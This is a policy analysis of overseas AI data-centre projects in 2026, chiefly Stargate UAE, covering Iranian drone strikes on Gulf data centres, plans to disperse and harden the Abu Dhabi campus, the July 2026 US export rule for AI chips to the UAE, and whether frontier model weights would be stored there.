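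The division of work at Narvik resembles the one that probably applies at Stargate UAE. In 2026 Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, formed a joint venture called Nordscale Operations to manage the site's facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. If OpenAI's models run at Narvik through Microsoft, OpenAI will have no contract with the companies whose staff look after the data halls. It would have to rely on Microsoft to set the rules and check that Nscale and Nordscale follow them. Microsoft has run data centres around the world for years, so this arrangement may be safer than OpenAI supervising a small landlord itself.

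The main attraction of Stargate UK was keeping sensitive work in the country, but local hosting offers less protection than the word "sovereign" suggests. British courts and regulators would have authority over the building, and ministries would not have to send their data abroad. As an American company, though, OpenAI would still be subject to the Cloud Act wherever it kept the data. The service would also depend on OpenAI, which would control the model even with the machines in Britain.

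OpenAI did not cite security as a reason for either withdrawal. In Britain it cited energy and regulation, and the press linked the regulatory concern to copyright. "Regulation" could include security rules, but no one involved is known to have said so. In Norway, OpenAI gave no reason and declined to tell ITPro whether it had the same concerns there, though energy is notably cheaper in the Nordic countries. An undisclosed security objection is possible but unlikely, since OpenAI later said it would use computing power in Norway through Microsoft.

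### xAI and Humain in Saudi Arabia

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made the largest foreign commitment by another American laboratory. In November 2025 it announced a framework agreement for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, the Saudi company that received a chip licence alongside G42. The chips allowed under that licence would fill about a seventh of the site, so the full project would need further approvals or chips imported under another company's licence.

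There is little sign that the agreement has become a lease. In October 2026 EnterpriseAM described Nebius, a cloud company that signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 megawatts, as Humain's first international anchor customer, which would be odd if xAI had already taken a firm share of a much larger site. Humain has ordered about 27,000 Nvidia chips, with the first 6,000 due in late 2026, and has set aside 50 megawatts of the later deliveries for an unnamed American client. The client could be xAI, but neither company has confirmed it.

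Humain's ownership raises the same question as in Abu Dhabi. Since 1 November 2026 the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has held 51 percent of Humain and the state oil company Aramco the other 49, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A laboratory that rents from Humain is therefore renting from the Saudi state, which would also control the police and the courts in a dispute over access or an inspection.

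Humain is still small compared with its plans. It wants 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The first loan for chips under its new state financing is worth up to SR1.1 billion (about $290 million) and covers about 25 megawatts of computing equipment, which is about a twentieth of the capacity of the site it announced with xAI.

### OpenAI's projects in Asia

OpenAI's most definite foreign contract after Stargate UAE is in Malaysia. On 8 September 2026 Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, said it had signed a multi-year deal to supply OpenAI from two Malaysian data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*. Firmus plans to use Vera Rubin chips. The companies have not disclosed OpenAI's share or the price. Firmus says its contracts with all customers, not only OpenAI, now exceed 900 megawatts. The Malaysian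 sites are among five that Firmus expects to open within 24 months, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI s'ancre en Malaisie, Firmus dépasse 900 MW de capacité sous contrat*.

Malaysia's reported role in chip smuggling is a reason to check shipments carefully, but chips are unlikely to be diverted once OpenAI is using the machines, as at Stargate UAE. The more important security question in Malaysia, as at Narvik, is what OpenAI's contract lets it require of the landlord's staff.

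In India, OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of the technology company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). OpenAI will start with 100 megawatts and may expand to one gigawatt, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business*. As in Britain, the partners want to keep sensitive data in the country and serve government users. They also expect to run OpenAI's "most advanced models" there, which goes further than what OpenAI promised for Norway or Britain.

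TCS has since committed $7.4 billion to a one-gigawatt HyperVault campus in Hyderabad (Stan, 2026, *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*). That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, which has the same planned capacity, so the TCS figure probably doesn't include most of the chips. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 100 megawatts will be in Hyderabad.

ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) described OpenAI's South Korean Stargate project in September as on pause, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. OpenAI had announced the project in October 2025 with the Samsung and SK groups, which also make much of the memory that AI chips need. A pause delays some local computing capacity but need not affect OpenAI's access to Korean memory chips.

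## Iranian attacks and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus, 2026

Until 2026, the debate over Stargate UAE was mostly about China. War with Iran added a danger that licence conditions and customer checks could not address. On 28 February, the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on several Iranian cities and killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026). Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE.

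### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

At about 4:30 pm on 1 March, objects hit one of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and started a fire, according to the incident log of AWS, its cloud division (2026). Firefighters cut the building's power, including its backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. A second UAE site lost power the next morning. AWS then confirmed that drones had struck both sites and that another had landed near one of its buildings in Bahrain and damaged it. Water from the firefighting caused further damage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

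AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power, so that an accident in one does not stop the others. The UAE region has three zones. Losing the first mainly hurt customers who had put everything there. The main storage service kept working because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of one zone. When the second zone failed, customers often could not read or write their stored data. They also could not start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, which the drones had not hit.

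AWS first expected repairs to take several hours. A day later it estimated at least a day, and by 30 April several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from a database company whose service runs partly on AWS. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore anything customers had kept only in the first zone. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. AWS had mentioned only one damaged building there in March, so later attacks probably hit others. Haranas reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies.

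AWS did not describe any of these buildings as destroyed, but structural damage, fire, water and the loss of power put them out of use for more than six months. Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of G42's Khazna, told Khaleej Times that all its data centres kept running during the conflict. Khazna has not reported a hit on any of them, so its record shows that its staff and suppliers coped with a war nearby but doesn't show whether its buildings can survive a strike.

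### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. American troops are stationed at the base, and Iran has targeted it during the war.

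Reuters wrote that the site's location was not publicly known. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image of it dates from about November 2025, so anyone able to buy such images could probably have found the site before the video appeared. Secrecy would do little to protect a project this large in flat desert.

The air base puts the campus at greater risk because a weapon aimed at the base could hit the campus by mistake, and because Iran can more easily present the campus as part of a military target. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) did so in September by describing the project as standing beside American launchpads. But the air defences that guard the base may also cover the data centre.

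Iran could also gain from the threat without firing at the site, if customers took their business elsewhere. Jasmin said that "everybody was concerned" and that customers asked whether Khazna still planned to build. Daniel Benaim, a State Department official for the region under President Biden, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Washington still eased its export rules for the UAE in July, despite the attacks.

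The danger remains. Khaleej Times reported in August that hostilities between the United States and Iran had escalated since a 14-point deal in June.

### The revised plan

In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his government was reviewing its critical infrastructure, including data centres, and would "close the gaps that were exposed", according to Khaleej Times.

In a Reuters report of 11 September, four of six unnamed sources said that the five-gigawatt campus under review would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Work on the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest would be built elsewhere. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

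G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, with details "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on infrastructure and did not address the redesign. Neither company denied the report. G42's answer is consistent with the report, since the first phase can go ahead on schedule while officials rethink the later phases.

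Almost all the evidence for the redesign comes from this one report. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, repeated it but said that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the plan. The discussions probably took place, since the sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, but it is less certain that the UAE will carry out what they described. The Tehran Times article went further than Reuters and said that the UAE was already abandoning the central campus.

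### What each measure would protect

Dispersal limits what Iran could destroy with one strike. Khazna expects single AI clusters of up to 250 megawatts. If the four gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE were split among 16 sites of that size, losing one would remove about 6 percent of that capacity. All 16 would still be within range of Iranian missiles, but Iran would need many more weapons to disable them all.

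Amazon's experience shows that putting machines in separate buildings isn't enough. Each site would need its own control software, user accounts and data so that it could run alone. This is fairly easy for inference but much harder for training, because training chips must communicate constantly.

Dispersal would also give G42 and its partners more perimeters to guard. Khazna has just over 230 operations specialists for more than 30 data centres, so it would have to hire many people and give them access to staff 16 more sites. The sites would also depend on the cables between them, which would carry users' requests and sometimes copies of models. Encryption can protect this data, but the cables could still be cut.

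Underground halls would protect the chips, but the service would remain easier to disrupt. Rock and concrete stop drones and fragments, and a deep tunnel can survive a large missile. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, however, so a 250-megawatt hall must release about 250 megawatts of heat, usually through coolers on the surface. Power lines, air intakes and entrances also reach the surface. An attacker could shut the hall down by hitting these surface points.

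Two of the Reuters sources said officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. OpenAI's commercial service would therefore probably stay outside the mountains. The UAE's mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Ras Al Khaimah is closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so there would be less warning of an attack. But a tunnel has few entrances, so guards could control access more easily than at a large site in the open.

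Air defence would protect everything within its range, including cooling equipment and nearby power lines. Three sources said planners were adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. The UAE had American missile-defence systems before the war, but drones still reached Amazon's buildings. An attacker can launch more cheap drones than the defenders have interceptors ready, and debris from an intercepted drone or missile can fall on the site. Jamming disrupts a drone's satellite navigation or its radio link to an operator, but does little against a drone that steers by its own sensors or a ballistic missile already on course.

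Blast-resistant concrete would help most against fragments and near misses like the one in Bahrain, and much less against a direct hit by a heavy missile. It does not protect equipment outside the walls. Jasmin said crews had already placed equipment on the roofs of the first two buildings. He did not say what it was, but data centres often keep their coolers there. The GB300 racks planned for the site depend on liquid cooling, so damage to the coolers could force an undamaged hall to shut down within minutes.

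Backup power and cooling would keep the site running if Iran hit a power station, a transmission line or a pump. They would have helped less at Amazon's first site, where firefighters switched off the generators. They would also be expensive to keep supplied. Diesel generators producing 200 megawatts burn about 1.2 million litres of fuel a day, and a large fuel store is a fire risk.

Some of a data centre's most important equipment is outside its fence. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection must extend to substations, cable routes, undersea links and every supplier with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). Reuters did not mention protecting undersea cables among the measures under discussion. If enough of these cables failed, an undamaged campus could still serve the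 UAE but not most of the foreign users Emirati officials hope to reach.

### What a strike could destroy or expose

The most obvious loss would be money and computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that each of the first two buildings costs about $3.8 billion, including its chips. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, put the cost of the campus at more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*), while Reuters gave $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible, since Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion for that gigawatt.

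OpenAI would have to send its users' requests to other sites or limit usage until it found spare capacity. Rebuilding could take more than a year, because Khazna needed about a year just to enclose the first two buildings. The owner would also need new chips, and perhaps new export licences for them.

A strike that destroyed the machines would not expose a model's weights. OpenAI could load the weights onto other chips if it kept copies elsewhere. If it were training a model in Abu Dhabi, it would lose the work done since it last saved a copy outside the site.

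Customers' data would be harder to replace. AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, as far as their rules on data location allowed. A ministry that may not send its data abroad can keep backups only inside the UAE, where the same war could destroy both the original and the backup. Two distant sites would be safer than one campus, but drones disabled two of Amazon's three Emirati zones within a day.

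A data hall that survives a strike may be a greater security problem than one that burns down. After the first strike in March, AWS needed the local authorities' permission to restore power and had to check that the buildings were safe for its staff. During such an outage, the cameras, electronic locks and activity logs may be off while firefighters, soldiers and repair crews walk past the racks. At Stargate UAE, most of these people would probably work for the Emirati state or Khazna's contractors, and OpenAI and Oracle might already have evacuated their employees.

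Chips would be easier to steal after a fire. Inspectors can count racks in a working hall, but someone could report working chips as destroyed in the fire and sell them. Location software would not expose this, because a stolen chip that stays offline looks the same as a burnt one. Inspectors would have to match serial numbers against the wreckage.

Storage drives would also need guarding because they keep their data when the power fails, although strong encryption makes that data unreadable without the key. The operators could keep the keys outside the UAE and decide in advance who may order an evacuation and who will guard the hall afterwards. None of the partners is known to have published such a plan.

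### The first 200 megawatts in December 2026

On 12 February, before the war, the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that it had put up the structures of the first two buildings and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* (2026). Jasmin said in August that the conflict had caused no delays, because Khazna already had hundreds of pieces of equipment in weatherproof storage at the site. He has an interest in saying so, but ALEC's earlier statement makes his claim easier to believe.

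By August crews were installing equipment inside both buildings. In mid-November the Gulf Data Centre Association, an industry group, expected the 200 megawatts to start up in the last quarter of 2026, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). Epoch AI expected a December start. No partner is known to have announced an opening by early December, so the buildings are probably close to completion but not yet serving users.

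"Open" could mean that Khazna had handed over a finished building on time, while OpenAI and Oracle still needed weeks to install and test the computers. It could also mean that the partners had started a few racks and announced that the site was running.

The association's report also gives a target of adding 250 megawatts every quarter after the first phase. At that rate the site would pass one gigawatt at the end of 2027, close to Epoch AI's forecast of January 2028, and reach the full five gigawatts in late 2031. Khazna would have to construct several buildings at once to keep that pace, and the authorities would have to choose the new sites soon.

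It is too late to move the first two buildings or put them underground. Their owners can still add interceptors, jammers, generators and some shielding, but Reuters did not report which of these the first phase will get, or whether any of them will be in place before the chips start running.

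## The July 2026 export rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 BIS allowed G42 and its cloud company, Core42, to import advanced AI chips without a licence until April 2027. G42's last known licence, from November 2025, had capped it at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. BIS gave the UAE government and eight large American companies the same permission with no end date. It did not ask for public comment first, because export-control law does not require it. The rule took effect four days before it was published in the Federal Register.

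### What the move to Group A:5 changed

Group D:3 is for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 is for those that raise concerns about missiles. While the UAE was in both groups, exporters could not use several licence exceptions for goods going there. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS gave the example of a company that could not send a drone to an Emirati defence show, even temporarily. Exporters can now use such exceptions. BIS also lifted its limits on American support for Emirati drone and missile projects.

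Membership of Group A:5 normally gives exporters access to another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets them send some military equipment, satellites and other sensitive goods without applying for a license for each shipment, if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions. For the UAE, BIS restricted STA to recipients named in a new list, Supplement No. 8. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the UAE belongs to none of the four international export-control regimes. BIS therefore vets individual Emirati recipients instead of approving the whole country, as it does for most other A:5 members.

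Moving the UAE to A:5 would by itself also have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. Since May 2025 BIS had enforced that requirement only for certain D-group countries and for companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents, and had exempted countries in A:5. BIS therefore had to restate the requirement to keep control of chips going to the UAE. It amended the regulation to name the UAE for weaker chips. For the strongest chips, it relied on comments in the rule's preamble, according to Baker McKenzie, and on a worldwide requirement left over from the AI diffusion rule. BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule in November 2026, and it is unclear what text now supports the requirement for the strongest chips.

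### Who can receive chips without a licence

An exporter can skip the licence only if BIS has listed both the ultimate consignee, who takes delivery, and every end user.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
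| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| Anyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or companies working under government contracts or grants, so G42 could not rely on a ministry's approval when building something for that ministry. The agencies can import as many chips as they can buy, including for military use. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, is also national security adviser, and may oversee agencies that would keep this access even if G42 lost its own.

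G42 and Core42 can receive chips but cannot use licence exception STA, so exporting satellites or military equipment to them may still require a licence. BIS's approval covers the American companies' subsidiaries, but on the G42 side it covers only the companies BIS named, and Khazna is not one of them. That probably doesn't matter while Khazna is only a landlord, because it neither takes delivery of the chips nor uses them.

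The eight American companies gained the most lasting benefit. They had previously needed licences that could take months and were often delayed, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Oracle, the planned operators of Stargate UAE, are both among the eight, so they could fill the site with their own chips even if G42 lost its approval. They can also use STA to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for the site.

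MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, is not on the list. BIS promised to review MGX's applications for chips and servers favourably, but the fund still needs a licence, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

A company that is not on the list may still be able to rent the chips. In July BIS did not yet treat renting as an export, so Core42's cloud customers probably did not count as end users. An Emirati firm that could not import any GB300s could have rented thousands from Core42. The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits such rentals by companies from China and other D:5 countries, but not by ordinary Emirati customers.

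### How another company joins the list

Any other company in the UAE, including an American one such as Anthropic, can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS tells the applicant within another five days and, if the request is approved, starts adding the company to the list. The approval can cover chips, STA or both.

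BIS said it would weigh national security, foreign policy and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it has not said what evidence it wants. The section of the regulations it cites for these requests does not specifically address them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, advises applicants in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) to describe their compliance programme, their organisational structure and how they would use the goods.

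The 2024 scheme for validated data centres was much more demanding than the new process. The Defense and Energy departments helped decide applications under that scheme but have no stated role in the new process. A 30-day limit also leaves little time to trace a company's owners or visit its site.

### One shipment to G42, before and after

Before July 2026, a server maker that wanted to send G42 100 racks of GB300s, which hold 7,200 chips, would have needed a licence. In its application, it would have told BIS who would receive the chips, how many there were and what they were for. BIS normally shares such applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments and leaves the decision to career staff, according to a letter from Kamlager-Dove, Meeks and other Democratic members of Congress that asked for a review of chip licences for the UAE.

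Even then, BIS reviewed the total and its conditions rather than each delivery. Once it had approved the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, an exporter could presumably ship these 100 racks as part of that total. BIS would have conducted another review when G42 wanted more.

| | Under the November 2025 licence | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, normally with other departments | The exporter, by checking the list |
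| Quantity | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | No limit |
| What BIS learns beforehand | Recipient, goods, quantity and intended use | Nothing, unless the exporter asks for advice |
| Location | BIS could require a particular site; the actual terms are secret | No site named; the list's address column is blank |
| Security and reports | Conditions attached to the licence | None in the rule |
| Refusal | BIS could refuse the next licence | BIS can remove G42 from the list |

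The exporter now confirms that G42 is on the list, checks for warning signs and ships the racks. If the racks leave from the United States, the exporter files a record in the government's Automated Export System, so officials can still see the shipment. Servers assembled in Taiwan or Mexico and sent straight to Abu Dhabi would normally not appear in that system.

BIS can remove G42 quickly because the arrangement is an administrative decision it can revise at any time, according to Squire Patton Boggs. But removal would mean acting against a company led by a close partner's national security adviser, over a matter that could involve billions of dollars. Refusing or delaying a single licence application was a much smaller step that BIS did not have to explain in public.

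BIS expects the rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year across all types of goods, or 25 hours of work and $950. The number of applications is small because one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, so each application no longer required may have been BIS's only advance notice of a very large purchase.

### Duties that remain without a licence

BIS kept its restrictions on the chips' end users and end uses. Chinese-owned companies still need a licence wherever they are, so Core42 could not lawfully give one of the 100 racks to a Chinese company's Dubai office without one. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will be used to train AI models for such companies for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

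General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing in controlled goods while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" of a violation, so Nvidia could not legally ignore strong evidence of diversion and keep supplying G42. Exporters must also keep records for five years. These rules can support a prosecution after a violation, but the prohibition depends on what the exporter knew, and an exporter in California may know little about what happens inside a data center in Abu Dhabi.

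The conditions on G42's earlier licences probably still apply to the chips it imported under them. Chips that arrived after 10 July came without those conditions, so G42 might have to report on some racks in a data hall but not on identical racks beside them. BIS has not said whether it asked G42 to treat them alike.

The rule sets no standard for buildings, staff vetting or inspections. Other protections have to come from sources such as Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, the UAE's May 2025 promises and G42's own Regulated Technology Environment. The November remote-access rule restored one duty by requiring exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres vet their clients. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities on diversion.

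### What happens on 6 April 2027

The published text gives only 6 April 2027 as the end date for G42's approval, although law firms give both 6 and 10 April. In the preamble, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they will have to apply to keep their status. Under a note in the list, the approval ends automatically on the same day "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

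The confusion probably comes from counting 270 days from different dates. Counting from 10 July, when the rule took effect, gives 6 April, while counting from 14 July, when it was published, gives 10 April. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) has the later date in quotation marks and may be based on an advance copy. In late August, the regulation itself, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), still had 6 April.

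The condition about becoming US companies appears only in the preamble. A preamble explains a rule and guides officials, but the note in the list is binding and does not mention nationality. Under the note's literal wording, G42's approval would end on 6 April even if it had become an American company by then, unless BIS issued a notice or moved it to the list of American companies. BIS could also extend the approval without any change in ownership. Several law firms, including Covington, combine the two passages and write that the approval lapses unless the companies become American.

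If G42 remains an Emirati company, it can use the same application process as everyone else. It would have to apply by about 2 March to allow 35 days for a decision and a reply, or earlier if BIS needs time to amend the list. Its compliance record would count in the decision, which gives it a reason to comply that the American companies don't have, because their status has no expiry date.

After expiry, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would remain legal, but G42 would need licences for new ones and for any that another company in the UAE transferred to it. Because there is no limit on quantity before the deadline, G42 has a strong incentive to import as many chips as it can afford and Nvidia can deliver.

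The rule's effect on Stargate UAE depends on who owns the chips. Even if the site meets the regional industry association's target of adding 250 megawatts a quarter, it would have at most about 450 megawatts by early April, so more than half of its chips would probably arrive later. Those chips will need a licence or a renewed approval if G42 takes delivery of them, but the deadline hardly matters if OpenAI or Oracle does.

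### Could G42 become an American company?

BIS did not define "U.S. company". Under the loosest reading, G42 would only have to register in an American state, which would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in control. Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, takes the phrase to mean a company headquartered in the United States. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) raises two other possibilities: the sale of a majority stake to an American company, or a separate American-controlled board for the most sensitive parts of the business. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

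A majority sale would transfer the most formal power, but American investors who wanted a financial return might keep the same managers, technicians and Emirati security ties. A separate board with authority over access to the chips would address the fear of Chinese access more directly, even if Sheikh Tahnoon kept most of the shares.

In the months before the rule, Emirati officials indicated that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 had held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. G42 declined to comment. In early November EnterpriseAM described the talks as exploratory, and no American buyer had been named. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had "substantial ties to the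 United States" and would comply with all requirements. G42 has not announced a sale, a new headquarters or an application to renew its approval.

American ownership might cost G42 customers. It sells governments in the Middle East and Africa computing power they can control themselves, but if G42 were American, the Cloud Act would let American investigators with a warrant reach their data. Andrew Leber of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of sovereign data centres. Part of Core42's product already runs on Microsoft's cloud, which weakens that pitch, but governments that accept an American supplier may still object to G42 itself being American-owned.

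EnterpriseAM offers several explanations for the deadline. Washington may want an easy way to end the arrangement if technology reaches China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. It may also want a stake in G42, like the one it took in Intel. The UAE also has leverage. It invests in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and two of G42's shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, would lose if G42's chip supply stopped. A renewal in April therefore seems more likely than a cut-off, though the US could demand a lot in return.

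### BIS's reasons and its critics

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by pointing to the UAE's military help. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its work against Iran and Iranian-backed groups, and its part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the Wall Street Journal, the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. UAE officials also pointed out to the White House that India won better trade treatment after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

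BIS also gave economic reasons. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centres. The rule does not make chip access conditional on that investment.

Little of this bears directly on whether G42 can keep chips away from China, because a country can be a dependable military ally against Iran and still do business with China. BIS's main argument on chip diversion is that the UAE runs an effective export-control system and cooperates with the American officer stationed there.

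Commerce Department staff had advised against easing the controls. According to a summary by the Russian news site Mail.ru, Politico reported in July that staff had warned in 2025 that G42 relied on insecure systems and on equipment and services from Huawei. Senior officials, including Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, reportedly set the warnings aside. The claim about Huawei contradicts G42's account that it had replaced its Chinese equipment. Neither the staff's evidence nor an independent inventory of G42's equipment is public, so it is unclear which account is right.

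The criticism in Congress came mostly from Democrats. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), issued on the day of the announcement, tied the rule to Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company and said the president had made $263 million from that deal. In August the Senate Banking Committee published a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which cited reports that intercepted communications had shown China trying to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. Two weeks later, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, announced another letter. Kamlager-Dove had already asked Kessler at a hearing whether he or Lutnick had discussed the UAE's export status with the cryptocurrency company or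 the president's family.

There is no public evidence that the investment bought the rule, and the war is a plausible reason for its timing. But the new process makes the conflict of interest harder to dismiss, because career staff in four departments used to have a say in chip licences, and now three of the president's senior appointees decide who joins the list.

A more practical worry is whether BIS can enforce the rule. BIS no longer checks the largest buyers in advance, so it has to rely more on catching violations afterwards. Its chief had called its enforcement understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The same staff must also police the new limits on remote access.

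The White House denied any conflict of interest, and an American official told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States. Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who praised G42's tracking plan at a House hearing in February, also testified there that the UAE worked to address American concerns about Chinese transactions when Washington raised them, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. This process can't address transactions that Washington doesn't know about.

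Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, rejected the idea that G42 would relax its security once it no longer needed licences. "This makes no sense and is inaccurate," he wrote, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He said the company would keep the controls it had designed with advice from Microsoft and the American government. G42 has good reason to do so until April, because it needs BIS's approval again. If BIS then makes the approval permanent, G42 will have less to lose by relaxing them.

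## Whether frontier model weights would be kept in Abu Dhabi

The July 2026 rule set out who may import chips into the UAE without a licence, but no published US rule now determines where OpenAI may keep the models that run on them, because BIS withdrew its control on weights in November. OpenAI has to decide that itself. In August 2026 it began offering Emirati customers "inference residency", under which it processes their ChatGPT requests only on chips inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Chips must hold a model's weights to run it, so copies of some OpenAI models are already in the UAE. They are presumably in data centres other than Stargate UAE, since no partner had announced its opening by early December. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep its strongest models in the country.

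### Where the weights sit while a model answers

Storage drives normally hold a model's weights in encrypted form. When a server starts, its software copies the weights through the server's ordinary memory into the much faster memory built into each AI chip. The chip generates a reply one token at a time, using a large part of the weights for each token. The weights must be decrypted before the chip can calculate with them, so the chips hold usable weights as long as the model is serving users.

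Patel and colleagues estimate that the weights of an advanced model take up a few terabytes. Two terabytes would fill the memory of seven GB300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, and the model would need at least one more chip for users' conversations. A rack of 72 chips could therefore hold several copies. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE have room for about 1,400 racks, so if all of them served the same model, the two buildings would contain well over a thousand copies.

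Limiting the site to inference would therefore not keep the weights out. OpenAI could in theory split a model, putting half of its layers in Virginia and half in Abu Dhabi, so that neither site had a usable file. But each token would require a round trip between the sites, which takes light in a glass fibre about 110 milliseconds, so a user would get fewer than ten tokens a second. The customer's data would also leave the country, which local hosting is supposed to prevent.

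### What the partners have said about the models

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, it named no models and made no commitment about weights. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Emirati agencies and companies would be able to "connect their data to the world's most advanced AI models", according to the joint announcement from SoftBank Group. An agency in Abu Dhabi could do that with a model in Texas, so his statement doesn't show where the weights will be.

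Microsoft said in November 2025 that its chips in the UAE served models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but that does not establish whether the developers' best models were among them. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42 International, said that the UAE wants "to export intelligence responsibly as we have long exported energy", according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. Running models on Emirati chips for users abroad would require weights in the country, though he did not say whose. The Emirati government claims that its 2025 framework with Washington set a new global benchmark for securing AI models, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The terms the two governments published at the time covered chips, customers and investment, but included no standard for protecting models.

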